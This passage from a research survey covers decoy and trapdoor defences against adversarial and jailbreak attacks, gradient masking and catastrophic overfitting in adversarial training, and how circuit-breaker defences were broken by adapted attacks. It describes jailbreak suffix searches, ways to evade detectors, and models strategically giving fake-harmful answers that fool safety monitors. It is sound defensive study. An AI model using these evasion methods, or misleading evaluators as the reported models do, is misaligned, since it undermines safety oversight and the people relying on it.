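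Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5% of the neurons each time and by planting several trapdoors for each label. On handwritten digits, the random sampling cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) defeated a version with random sampling on small photographs. With the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the attack succeeded every time, while the originally reported success rate for alterations of the same size was 2%. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the detector rejected half of ordinary images.

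Bryniarski and colleagues also ran plain FGSM against the same defence, and the detector recognized those attacks almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. The trapdoors steered a search that wasn't designed to avoid them, but failed to steer one that penalized any resemblance to them. They made the network's other weaknesses harder to find by chance but did not remove them.

### Several decoys for one search

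Planting more decoys makes it harder for an attacker to learn where they all are. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) tested this by defending text classifiers against searches for a universal trigger, a short phrase that gives almost any text the wrong label. The search starts from a neutral phrase like "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in the words that most reduce the loss for the label the attacker wants, keeping several of the best candidates. A two-word trigger reduced the accuracy of an undefended film-review classifier to below 2%.

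DARCY chooses one or more trapdoor words for each label. To protect the label "positive", it might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews and train the classifier to call them positive. It picks words that move the classifier's output as far as possible from the other labels, and gives different labels words with very different meanings. A second, smaller network learns to recognize the outputs that trapdoor words produce. The extra training barely affected the classifier's performance on ordinary text.

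DARCY usually reached a detection AUC of 0.99 against unsuspecting attackers. More careful attackers skipped the 20 best candidate words at every step, assuming that trapdoor words would be among them. In one such test, on a classifier built from the language model BERT, DARCY caught only 1.6% of attacks with one trapdoor word per label, but 89.4% with five.

Other attackers ran ten searches, treated the results as likely trapdoors, and trained their own detector to help them avoid DARCY's. DARCY then caught almost no attacks when each label had one trapdoor, but it still caught over 98% when each label had ten or more. Random restarts would have worked well in the two-hill landscape, but here the searches kept ending at the same few trapdoors even from random starting words, so the attackers never learned about the others.

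Attackers with access to DARCY's detector could include it in their search, much as Carlini did with the signature. When they did, detection fell sharply with either one or five trapdoors per label. More decoys therefore protect against an attacker who must infer their positions from failed searches, but much less against one who can measure how close each candidate is to a decoy.

### Harmless decoys in a language model

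A trapdoor in a classifier is a real failure, because the network does mislabel the altered image. An inspector who only wanted to know whether the classifier could be fooled would get the right answer, but would miss the other weaknesses. To make a network look safe, a decoy has to attract the search and be harmless.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, trained decoys like this into language models. The attacks in question add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. They adjust the suffix to make the model more likely to begin a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is how to make a bomb". The attacker's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that reply. Snare selects 100 rare tokens as bait and fine-tunes the model with four penalties, along with a term that preserves its ordinary abilities:

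- Putting a bait token into a random suffix must lower the attacker's loss by some margin.
- The gradient must rank a bait token above every other token the attacker could swap in.
- The attacker's loss on a suffix with a bait token must stay above a floor.
- A suffix with a bait token must make a fixed harmless reply, which isn't worded as a refusal, more likely than the harmful one.

The first and third penalties together create a local minimum, like the lower hill in the earlier example turned upside down. Its loss is lower than that of its surroundings but too high for the attack to succeed. Suppose a random suffix has a loss of 20, the margin is 2 and the floor is 10. The loss with a bait token must then lie between 10 and 18. Adding the token lowers the loss, but the harmful reply still has a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The second penalty shapes the slopes that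 lead to this minimum, as Gradient Slingshots did for images. The fourth exploits attackers who stop searching when a reply lacks a phrase like "I'm sorry" because they assume the attack has succeeded.

Du and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters against five suffix attacks. Snare reduced the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply from 53% to 8.3%. The owner could recognize 88% of the remaining successes by the bait tokens in the prompt, so about 1% of all attempts were both successful and untraceable. Most of the improvement therefore came from attacks that failed outright. The decoys may not explain all of this drop, because the last two penalties make harmful replies less likely, and that effect may carry over to suffixes without bait.

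The team reports that Snare also held up against attackers who adapted to it. Shan and colleagues had reported similar results from early tests of their own defense, but Carlini later broke the version they had tested.

### Replies that fool the attacker's judge

A language model can search for attacks by learning from the target's replies instead of its gradients. A judge, usually another language model, scores how fully each reply complies, so a defender can disrupt the search by making the judge give the wrong score.

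An attacker can tell from an ordinary refusal that a prompt has failed. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined successful attacks on one filter by PAIR, an automated attack method. Of these attacks, 12% succeeded at the first step, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. The team attributes the rise to attackers learning from each refusal, though repeated attempts would have produced some of the later successes even without feedback.

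ProAct replaces refusals with decoys, using three components separate from the target model. The first detects refusals. When the target refuses, the second receives a short summary of the request and writes a reply that looks compliant but contains nothing harmful, such as a meaningless string of emoji described as encoded instructions. The third scores this reply as an attacker's judge might, and sends it back for revision until it passes or the system runs out of attempts. If the attacker's judge then accepts the reply, the attacker records a success and stops.

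Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with six target models, four attack methods and four sets of harmful requests. It reduced the attackers' success rate by an average of 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the target, with the smallest reduction for the model that had resisted best without it. On one set of requests, PAIR's success rate against a small Qwen model fell from 90% to zero. X-Teaming, which works through long conversations, was harder to stop. On another set, its success rate against the same model fell only from 97% to 78%. In a further analysis, about 69% of the successful defences occurred because the attacker's judge accepted a decoy and ended the search. ProAct did not affect performance on a standard instruction-following test, because it acts only when the target refuses.

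One weakness of these tests is that GPT-4.1-mini ran both the attackers and ProAct's own judge, so ProAct could refine its decoys against a judge very similar to the one it had to mislead. In a separate check, a judge based on the stronger GPT-5 still rated the decoys 4.52 out of 5 for compliance on average, compared with 4.80 from one based on GPT-4.1-mini. Judges built on newer models may be harder to mislead.

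*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one of several cooperating language models is told to give vague, overly detailed answers that make attackers think they have almost succeeded.

### How judge errors limit an attacker

How much protection can decoys give if the attacker simply keeps trying? Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, answer this with a probability model. The quantity that matters most is the misdirection-induced false-positive rate:

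γ = P(the attacker's judge accepts the reply, given that the defence detected the attack)

Here the defence responds with a decoy to every attack it detects. The model also uses β_D, the probability that the defence misses a harmful reply, and β_A, the probability that the attacker's judge rejects a harmful reply. K is the number of accepted replies that the attacker can check reliably, for example by having a person read them.

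Soosahabi and Namsani assume the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would draw a harmful reply from the unprotected model. Each attempt then has a probability of β_D(1 − β_A) of producing a real success that the judge accepts, and a probability of γ(1 − β_D) of producing a decoy that the judge accepts. If the defence refuses instead of sending decoys, γ is zero, and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. With decoys, the attacker's chance of success can never exceed

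1 − (1 + β_D(1 − β_A) / (γ(1 − β_D)))⁻ᴷ

however many attempts it makes.

One of the paper's examples uses a panel of six judges that accepts a reply if at least three give it a high score. The panel accepted 71% of decoys and rejected 3% of harmful replies, so γ is 0.71 and β_A is 0.03. If the defence misses 5% of harmful replies, each attempt has a probability of 0.05 × 0.97, or 0.0485, of producing a real success that the panel accepts. With ordinary refusals, the probability of at least one such success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.9515¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%.

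With decoys, each attempt also produces an accepted decoy with probability 0.71 × 0.95 = 0.6745. The share of accepted replies that are real is therefore only 0.0485 / (0.0485 + 0.6745), or 6.7%. An attacker who can check one reply succeeds at most 6.7% of the time, and one who can check five succeeds at most 29% of the time.

A stricter panel, which required very high scores from at least four judges, accepted only 8% of decoys but also rejected 18% of harmful replies. With this panel, the bound rises to 35% with one check and 88% with five. With the original panel, the bound reaches about 97% with 50 checks, so decoys make success harder without ruling it out. The model doesn't apply to attackers who can easily verify every attempt, such as those seeking a key that they can simply try.

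The two researchers also ran complete attacks on 50 harmful requests at a time. Each decoy had a friendly opening, harmless text built from the request's shuffled words, and a follow-up question. PAIR succeeded on five of the 50 requests when the defence refused and on none when it sent decoys. The researchers then warned PAIR's judge about decoys and required each success to be repeatable. This time PAIR reported 37 successes, but 35 were decoys that the judge had accepted despite the warning. The other two were real, and the difference between two and the five under refusal is too small to mean much.

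These decoys cause a different error from the ones in earlier sections. If the judge accepts them, the model looks more dangerous than it is. The inspector may stop at a false success, or use up the available checks on false successes, and never reach a real failure.

### Decoys in the weights and decoys around the model

The decoys in ProAct, *HoneyTrap*, and Soosahabi and Namsani's work all come from software around the target model, which leaves the model's weights and loss landscape unchanged. An inspector who queries the model directly won't encounter them. These systems reveal a weakness in searches that rely on a judge, but they aren't evidence that a network's weights can mislead a search.

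Trapdoors, DARCY's planted words and Snare's bait tokens are evidence of that, because they are in the weights and are copied with the network. They can even survive an indirect copy. When Shan and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on a protected network's answers, the substitute acquired the trapdoors too, and the owner could detect more than 95% of the attacks that used the substitute. All three methods are of the engineered kind.

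The bound on the attacker's success does not depend on where the decoys come from, so decoys that a model produced unprompted would affect a judge in the same way. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading language models produce such decoys unprompted, responding to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or useless in practice. They found no apparent cause for this behaviour, which varied unpredictably even between models of the same family, but more capable models were better at it.

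These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor that Panfilov and colleagues tested, which makes benchmark scores that depend on such monitors unreliable. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still detect the false answers. Unlike a trapdoor, this behaviour misleads whoever scores the replies and need not affect the gradients. It is still a decoy that comes from a model's own weights, and nobody is known to have put it there.

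## Networks that learned to weaken single-step attacks

Snare's bait tokens and the tunnels of Gradient Slingshots exist because someone wrote a loss that rewarded them. Adversarial training is meant only to produce a classifier that resists attack, but it sometimes produces one whose gradients misdirect the attack instead. Researchers have studied this failure since 2017, and it is the best evidence that a misleading landscape can form without anyone designing it.

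### A training problem with two solutions

Adversarial training attacks a classifier throughout its training and updates the weights on the attacked images, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image that moves no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the worst such change for a given image, and the outer minimum is the set of weights that does best against those changes. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack. PGD gives a close approximation, but its many steps can make training ten times slower than with FGSM.

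With FGSM in place of the inner maximum, training minimizes the loss at the point x_FGSM where that single step lands. Florian Tramèr and his co-workers point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible enough network can bring this loss close to zero in two ways:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y)

The first line describes a robust network, and the second describes the masked network, in which damaging changes exist but FGSM misses them. The team calls this second solution a degenerate minimum.

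A small ripple in the loss is enough to mislead FGSM on a one-pixel image. Let δ, the change to the pixel, run from −1 to 1, and let the loss be 1 − 3δ for δ up to 0.3 and 0.1 beyond that. The slope at δ = 0 is −3, so FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 4. Training could respond by lowering the loss for negative δ, but it could also add the ripple used earlier on the two-hill landscape, 0.01 · sin(1000δ). The slope at δ = 0 is then −3 + 10 = 7, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.11, even though the loss at δ = −1 is still about 4. The slope is negative at about 60% of nearby points, so a tiny random step before computing the slope would give the attack the right direction about that often.

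The two formulas show that either solution satisfies the objective, but not that gradient descent would find the second, degenerate one. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the sign function in FGSM has zero slope almost everywhere, so no gradient flows back through the attack. Each update treats the attacked image as an ordinary training example and does not directly reward weights that weaken the attack. But the updated weights determine the next attack on the same image, so the network can still move towards the degenerate solution over repeated updates.

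### The case of Inception v3

Tramèr's team found the degenerate solution in an Inception v3 image classifier that other researchers had already trained and believed to be robust. It had been adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs using a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label the network considers least likely. The team compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 test images. The single step achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack achieved on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

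The loss surface had become steep and sharply curved close to each image, so its slopes were large but uninformative. The network was not defeating the gradient attack by being flat, with no slope to follow, because the average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

The error rates below are for changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
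|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One step computed on a different network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

An inspector who used only the single-step attack would have concluded that it did little harm. But an attack that used half of its allowed change to the input on a random step and computed only one gradient did more damage than one that followed the network's gradients twice, whereas the reverse was true on the ordinary network. Even a step computed on a different network worked better against this network than a step computed on the network itself.

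Adversarial training mostly weakened FGSM's alterations. If the network had simply memorized what they look like, as in ordinary overfitting, they would still fool other networks. But single-step attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while attacks computed on the adversarially trained network gave it only 31.1%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* compares this with reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. The developers wanted the network to resist attacks, but the objective measured only its loss on attacks generated from its own gradients. The weights therefore determined both the network's predictions and how strong those attacks were. The comparison applies to the flaw in the objective. It doesn't imply that the classifier represented the attack, and nothing in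 the experiments suggests that it did.

The effect also appeared on MNIST's handwritten digits. In two of the architectures tested, the single step's share of the achievable loss fell from 17% and 25% to about zero. It fell from 49% to 16% in a network that remained close to linear, and from 25% to 8% in one that randomly deleted parts of the input during training. The team also tried training with the stronger attack that had exposed the first network, the one with a random step. The resulting network correctly classified more than 90% of digits attacked that way, but only 18% of digits attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

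### Catastrophic overfitting

Interest in fast adversarial training revived in 2020, when Eric Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM with a random start could train networks about as robust as those trained with PGD, using a tenth of the computation. They also described a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to about zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM jumps. The network rarely recovers by itself.

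Later experiments soon cast doubt on the early explanations, several of which Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues review in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022). Wong's team suspected that the collapse occurred because FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion then trained with PGD restricted to changes of that kind, and training did not collapse. They proposed that a random start helps by making the changes smaller on average, but later work prevented the collapse with larger changes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts matter because they let training recover. In its experiments, training also succeeded without a random start if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

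Researchers agree more about what the landscape looks like after the collapse. Hoki Kim and colleagues found that part of an FGSM step then fools the network, although the whole step does not. The failures lie between the original image and the point where the attack lands, so FGSM misses them.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, showed that training on a different attack produced a different distortion, one that defeated that attack. They trained with one step of DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the nearest wrong answer and moves only that far. It divides the gap between two labels' scores by how steeply that gap changes near the image. A gap of 2 and a steepness of 100 give a step of 0.02, and a surface ten times steeper would give a step of 0.002. Training collapsed here too, because DeepFool's steps had become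 too short to reach a wrong answer. The network had no new region of wrong answers partway along the step.

### What sets off the collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced the collapse deliberately to look for its cause. They added a faint pattern to each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The pattern depended only on the photograph's label. They then trained with FGSM, allowing changes of up to 4 or 6 brightness levels out of 255, which does not normally cause a collapse. When the pattern was much fainter than the permitted change, the network did not use it and trained normally. When the pattern was much stronger, the network could classify robustly from the pattern alone. When the pattern was about as strong as the permitted change, robustness fell to zero.

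Their proposed explanation is based on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the input moves. A pattern of middling strength is easy to learn but not robust, so the network has to combine it with harder features of the photographs, which makes the network less linear and raises the curvature. This happened at first under both FGSM and PGD training. PGD can find damaging changes on a curved surface, so further training with it reduced the curvature again. Once the surface was too curved for FGSM's single step, FGSM's examples no longer forced the network to use the harder features, and it went back to relying on the easy pattern. Its final curvature was a hundred times that of the PGD-trained network.

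A control experiment supports this account. The team removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the added patterns, leaving nothing to combine. The curvature stayed low and no setting caused a collapse. The case is weaker for ordinary photographs, because nobody has identified the features responsible. The curvature does follow the same course on unaltered CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail prevented the collapse at an attack size of 8 brightness levels, but not at 16.

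Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse much more closely. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The only early warning was a decline in that similarity over the previous 200 to 300 batches, which checking once per epoch would miss.

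Pan then moved in a straight line through weight space from a still-robust running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss, with the attack recomputed at every point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual level the whole way, but robustness fell by 69–77%. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift along directions in which the training loss is almost flat, and that training does nothing to pull them back.

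This partly conflicts with the idea of a shortcut, in which training gains something by disabling the attack rather than merely failing to prevent the weights from wandering. Pan's measurements favour wandering as the explanation for the moment of collapse, but they don't rule out a push from training. Accuracy on unaltered images improved, as one would expect if the network had given up the features that robustness requires. Pan also found that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, strong enough to drag the running average along eventually, whereas pure wandering would have no preferred direction. The most likely explanation seems to be a weak push with nothing to oppose it. On either account, training can produce weights that mislead an attack even though no update was computed to mislead it.

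### Labels hidden in the gradient

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that FGSM's alterations carry information even after the collapse, although they look like noise and several researchers described them as meaningless. The team gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label and computed the FGSM step as if that label were correct. This step is supposed to make the label less likely, so an ordinary network should predict it less than 10% of the time. A collapsed network trained with changes of up to 16 brightness levels predicted it more than 90% of the time, and the figure reached about 40% for one trained with changes of up to 8 levels.

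The network's gradient had therefore come to carry information about the label used to compute it, and the network used that information to classify the altered image. He et al. call this self-fitting. The ability grew gradually as training continued after the collapse, so it may be partly a result of the collapse. Once the attack no longer does any harm, its alterations reliably indicate the correct label, and further training teaches the network to use them.

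Much of this ability depended on one of the 64 channels in the first layer. Removing that channel cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images. The removal did not restore robustness to PGD, although further training afterward restored it for some epochs. The loss of robustness was more spread out across the network. When Pan reset the parts that had changed most to their earlier values, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse.

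In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the collapse as a kind of backdoor. They argue that a collapsed network has separate pathways for the image's content and the attack's alterations, and that the alterations for each class share a component that works like a trigger. To test this, they kept a running average of the alterations for each class and penalized the network when new alterations resembled it. After FGSM training with a random start, the network's accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 34% with the penalty and 0% without it.

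The analogy is useful but loose, because these triggers make the network give the right answer, while an attacker's trigger makes it give a wrong answer that the attacker chose. Zhao, Zhang and their co-workers therefore consider the collapse closer to "unlearnable" datasets, in which somebody adds a pattern to every training image so that networks learn the pattern instead of the content. In a collapsed network, the pattern comes from the network's own gradient rather than from a person.

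### How far this is from steering

Self-fitting comes closest to steering in this line of research. The attack lands, without stalling or wandering, on an image that the network classifies correctly because the attack produced it.

But nobody chooses the destination here, whereas Bareeva and colleagues picked a Dalmatian or a penguin and then trained a route to it. FGSM's formula sets the length of its step and the network's slopes set the direction, so the search lands wherever one full step ends. The attack finds no error there, as it would with a robust network. This also isn't a decoy in the earlier sense, because the inspector finds nothing that looks like a result.

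There is also no sign that the networks had a goal of weakening the attack. These classifiers map small images to labels. They have no objective beyond the current image and could not represent any benefit from weakening the attack. Both the steps that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe and the drift that Pan measured are enough to produce the effect without such a goal.

The misdirection is also narrow. In most of these networks, ten steps of PGD are enough to find errors. In every case, the attack was also part of training. Neural Cleanse and feature visualization normally run on a finished network, whose training didn't depend on their results, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect the landscape to mislead them. That would change if developers began using the results of those probes to train networks.

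### Remedies

The degenerate solution exists because the network's weights influence the attack meant to test them. Ensemble adversarial training removes that influence for some batches by drawing their attacks from one of several other networks whose weights are fixed. The remaining batches use attacks from the network in training. An attack that fools one network often fools another, so the attacks from the fixed networks are reasonably strong. Because training cannot weaken these attacks, the network can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

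*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this restored most of the information in Inception v3's gradients. With three fixed networks as extra sources, the single-step attack achieved 18% of the multi-step attack's loss, close to the 19% it achieved on the ordinary network. The worst error rate under attacks computed on networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. Error under the network's own single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. Part of this rise came from training on that attack less often, but part probably came from the attack working properly again, which would make the higher error rate a more accurate measurement. Multi-step attacks computed on the network itself still succeeded about as often as before, so the method removed much of the masking without making the network robust.

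Training on PGD still lets the network influence the attack, but makes that influence harder to exploit. A ripple in the loss near the original image can send FGSM's single step in the wrong direction. PGD recomputes the slope after each short step, so a network would have to mislead it repeatedly along the path. PGD training also takes longer. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than twenty methods under the same conditions, training on CIFAR-10 took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and 7,000 with PGD.

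Other remedies penalize the distortion directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalizes disagreement between the gradients at two nearby points. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, penalize differences between the network's outputs on single-step and multi-step attacks, and report robustness on a par with PGD training. How well such penalties work depends on their strength and on the size of the permitted changes. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of 16 brightness levels, all three of their GradAlign runs still collapsed. All three runs remained stable with their own penalty, which applies to weights unusually far from their layer's average.

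A penalty can also give the network a new way to mislead the attack. Pan's method penalizes differences between the outputs for the original image and the attacked one. According to Pan, measuring from the attack's random starting point instead would reward the network for flattening the direction the attack follows, which would encourage masking. The evidence is mixed, since one run in Pan's appendix that measured from the random starting point finished with good robustness. Still, the reasoning fits the other cases. The original image does not change with the weights, so it gives the penalty a fixed reference point.

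Researchers can also undo the drift after it starts. Zhao, Zhang and their co-workers fine-tuned collapsed networks on unaltered images for one epoch. This restored stable training, but the effect tended not to last. Pan's method checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and, if it has dropped by more than 8 percentage points from its best value, replaces the weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this reset, and none collapsed with it. A late reset can fail. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average had begun to drift too, and final robustness was 8% instead of 51%. The reset could not bring plain FGSM training to the same level, because there the average drifts along with the weights. Four runs are too few to show that collapses are rare with the reset, and Pan calculates that the results are consistent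 with a true rate as high as 53%.

The best single-step training methods now make networks almost as robust as PGD training does. Pan and Yao measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.5%, and two single-step methods scored 50.0% and 50.1% in less than half the time. Other methods were unreliable. One that encourages a locally linear loss averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

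### Stronger attacks in training

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state that, in the standard setting, training with enough attack steps avoids catastrophic overfitting. But several studies have found related effects with multi-step attacks, so the weakness of FGSM may not be the whole problem.

The collapse is not limited to single-step training, since He and colleagues also found it in multi-step training that uses few steps or large steps. Networks trained on FGSM can also mislead stronger attacks. After the collapse that Pan tracked, accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86%, although ten steps defeated the network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw a more serious case on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, again with added patterns. After that collapse, even their full PGD attack failed to find errors, while AutoAttack found them.

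Some remedies may have made the masking work against stronger attacks instead of removing it. For most methods in Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50 steps of PGD. For the method that Kim and colleagues designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, it was 13 points lower, at 38% under AutoAttack and 51% under PGD. AutoAttack is stronger in several ways, so a gap does not prove masking, but one this large is a reason to suspect it.

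The clearest case of gradient masking after training on strong attacks comes from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained MNIST classifiers against three multi-step attacks at once. The first could change every pixel slightly. The second limited the sum of all changes, so it could alter a few pixels a great deal, and the third limited their combined Euclidean length. The resulting network resisted small changes to every pixel. It also appeared to resist the other two attacks, but attacks that use no gradients found many errors, and accuracy against all three types of change was only 52%. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that training on strong gradient attacks can produce masking, contrary to what others had thought.

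MNIST makes this unusually easy. More than 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are completely black (0) or white (1). A filter that turns everything below 0.5 black and everything above it white therefore loses little information, and it cancels any change of up to 0.3 to a black or white pixel. The filter's slope is also zero at both values, so the gradient doesn't reveal that changing a pixel from 0 to 1 would flip the filter's output. The filter thus provides real robustness to small changes in pixel values but hides the network's weakness to large ones.

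*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports evidence of such filters. Networks with more of them in their first layer were more vulnerable to attacks that use no gradients, and networks trained with a method that produced fewer of them resisted those attacks better. These classifiers learned something very similar to a staircase function over their inputs, because it lowered the training loss by making them robust to small changes. The researchers who tried to build a gradient hacker by hand saw no reason why gradient descent would learn such a function. The masking was a side effect of a useful filter, so a better PGD attack during training would not necessarily have removed it.

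## Language models trained to resist attack search and fine-tuning

Some defences train a language model with the aim of withstanding a search for harmful prompts, and others with the aim of withstanding fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the weights. Several looked strong in their first tests but much weaker when other researchers repeated the search with different settings. A misleading landscape can produce this pattern, but so can a weak first search, and searches over text are often weak.

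### Searching over tokens and embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers work on. The loss varies smoothly with these numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to them. But only a tiny fraction of the possible lists belong to real tokens, so a prompt search has to jump from one token to another, and the gradient predicts the change in loss accurately only for short moves.

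Suppose an embedding is a single number e, and the attacker wants to minimize a loss of 3 + (e − 1)². The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 4 and the slope is −2. The possible replacements are at 0.5 and 3. Extending the slope in a straight line predicts a loss of 3 for the token at 0.5 and −2 for the token at 3, so the search ranks the token at 3 first. Its actual loss is 7, higher than the current 4, while the token at 0.5 would have lowered the loss to 3.25. A search that checked only its top candidate would stop at the current token, even though the landscape is a simple bowl with no masking.

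In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient-based prompt attacks unreliable for this kind of reason and generally recommend searching over text directly. GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. A failed prompt search is therefore equally weak evidence of robustness and of masking.

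Searching over embeddings avoids the jumps because the attacker adjusts the numbers directly, much as PGD adjusts pixels. In the example, this search reaches the lowest loss of 3 at e = 1. No token has that embedding, so the result doesn't prove that any prompt would work. But every prompt corresponds to some setting of the embeddings, so a good enough embedding search should find a failure whenever a prompt of the same length could cause one. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) therefore uses such searches as worst-case tests.

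*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that these searches, when unrestricted, essentially always succeeded against every defence it compared. The successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the original embeddings. To compare the defences, the researchers let the attacker control only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

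### Circuit breakers

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the reply itself by changing the model's representations, which are the activations inside it as it processes text. Their training uses two losses:

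L_harmful = max(0, cos(r_new(x), r_old(x))) for harmful text x

L_ordinary = ‖r_new(x) − r_old(x)‖ for ordinary text x

Here r_old is the representation in the original model and r_new is the one in the model under training. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old representation of some harmful text is (3, 4), a new one of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96, and (4, −3) gives a loss of zero. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two count equally. After training, when the model starts to write something harmful, its later layers receive activations unrelated to the ones they need to continue.

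Neither loss refers to an attack or its gradients. If circuit breakers mislead a search, the misleading landscape is a by-product.

The reported robustness was high. On Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate of harmful replies fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine attacks and plain requests. The success rate of an embedding attack fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on that model and from 92.1% to 15.7% on a Mistral model. Scores on a conversation benchmark hardly changed.

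Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, considered the embedding results suspiciously good. In other fields, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so if this attack fails, something is wrong with the search. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that this rule might not carry over directly to language models. A model that had lost the ability to write harmful replies would resist even an unlimited attack. A low success rate is therefore a reason to check the search, but not proof that it is broken.

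Another warning sign in the original results was that the embedding attack, which could choose inputs that no text can produce, succeeded less often than PAIR on the Mistral model with circuit breakers. PAIR only sends text, and it succeeded 23.3% of the time.

Schwinn and Geisler made three simple changes to the embedding attack, without tuning them, and it succeeded every time against both models. Two of the changes improved the search and raised the success rate to 57.2% on the Mistral model and 51.7% on Llama. The third gave each attack several chances to produce a harmful reply, which raised the rate to 100% on both. The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler checked 40 of the automated judge's verdicts by hand. Of the 20 replies judged harmful, one was harmless, and of the 20 judged harmless, three were harmful.

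This looks like a mild form of masking at most, because the improved attack still reached harmful replies by following gradients. But the circuit breakers cut the original attack's success rate on Llama from 80.4% to 9.6%, either by changing the slopes or by making harmful replies less likely at the points where the search stopped.

The problem extends well beyond this defence, since Nasr and colleagues overcame 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each.

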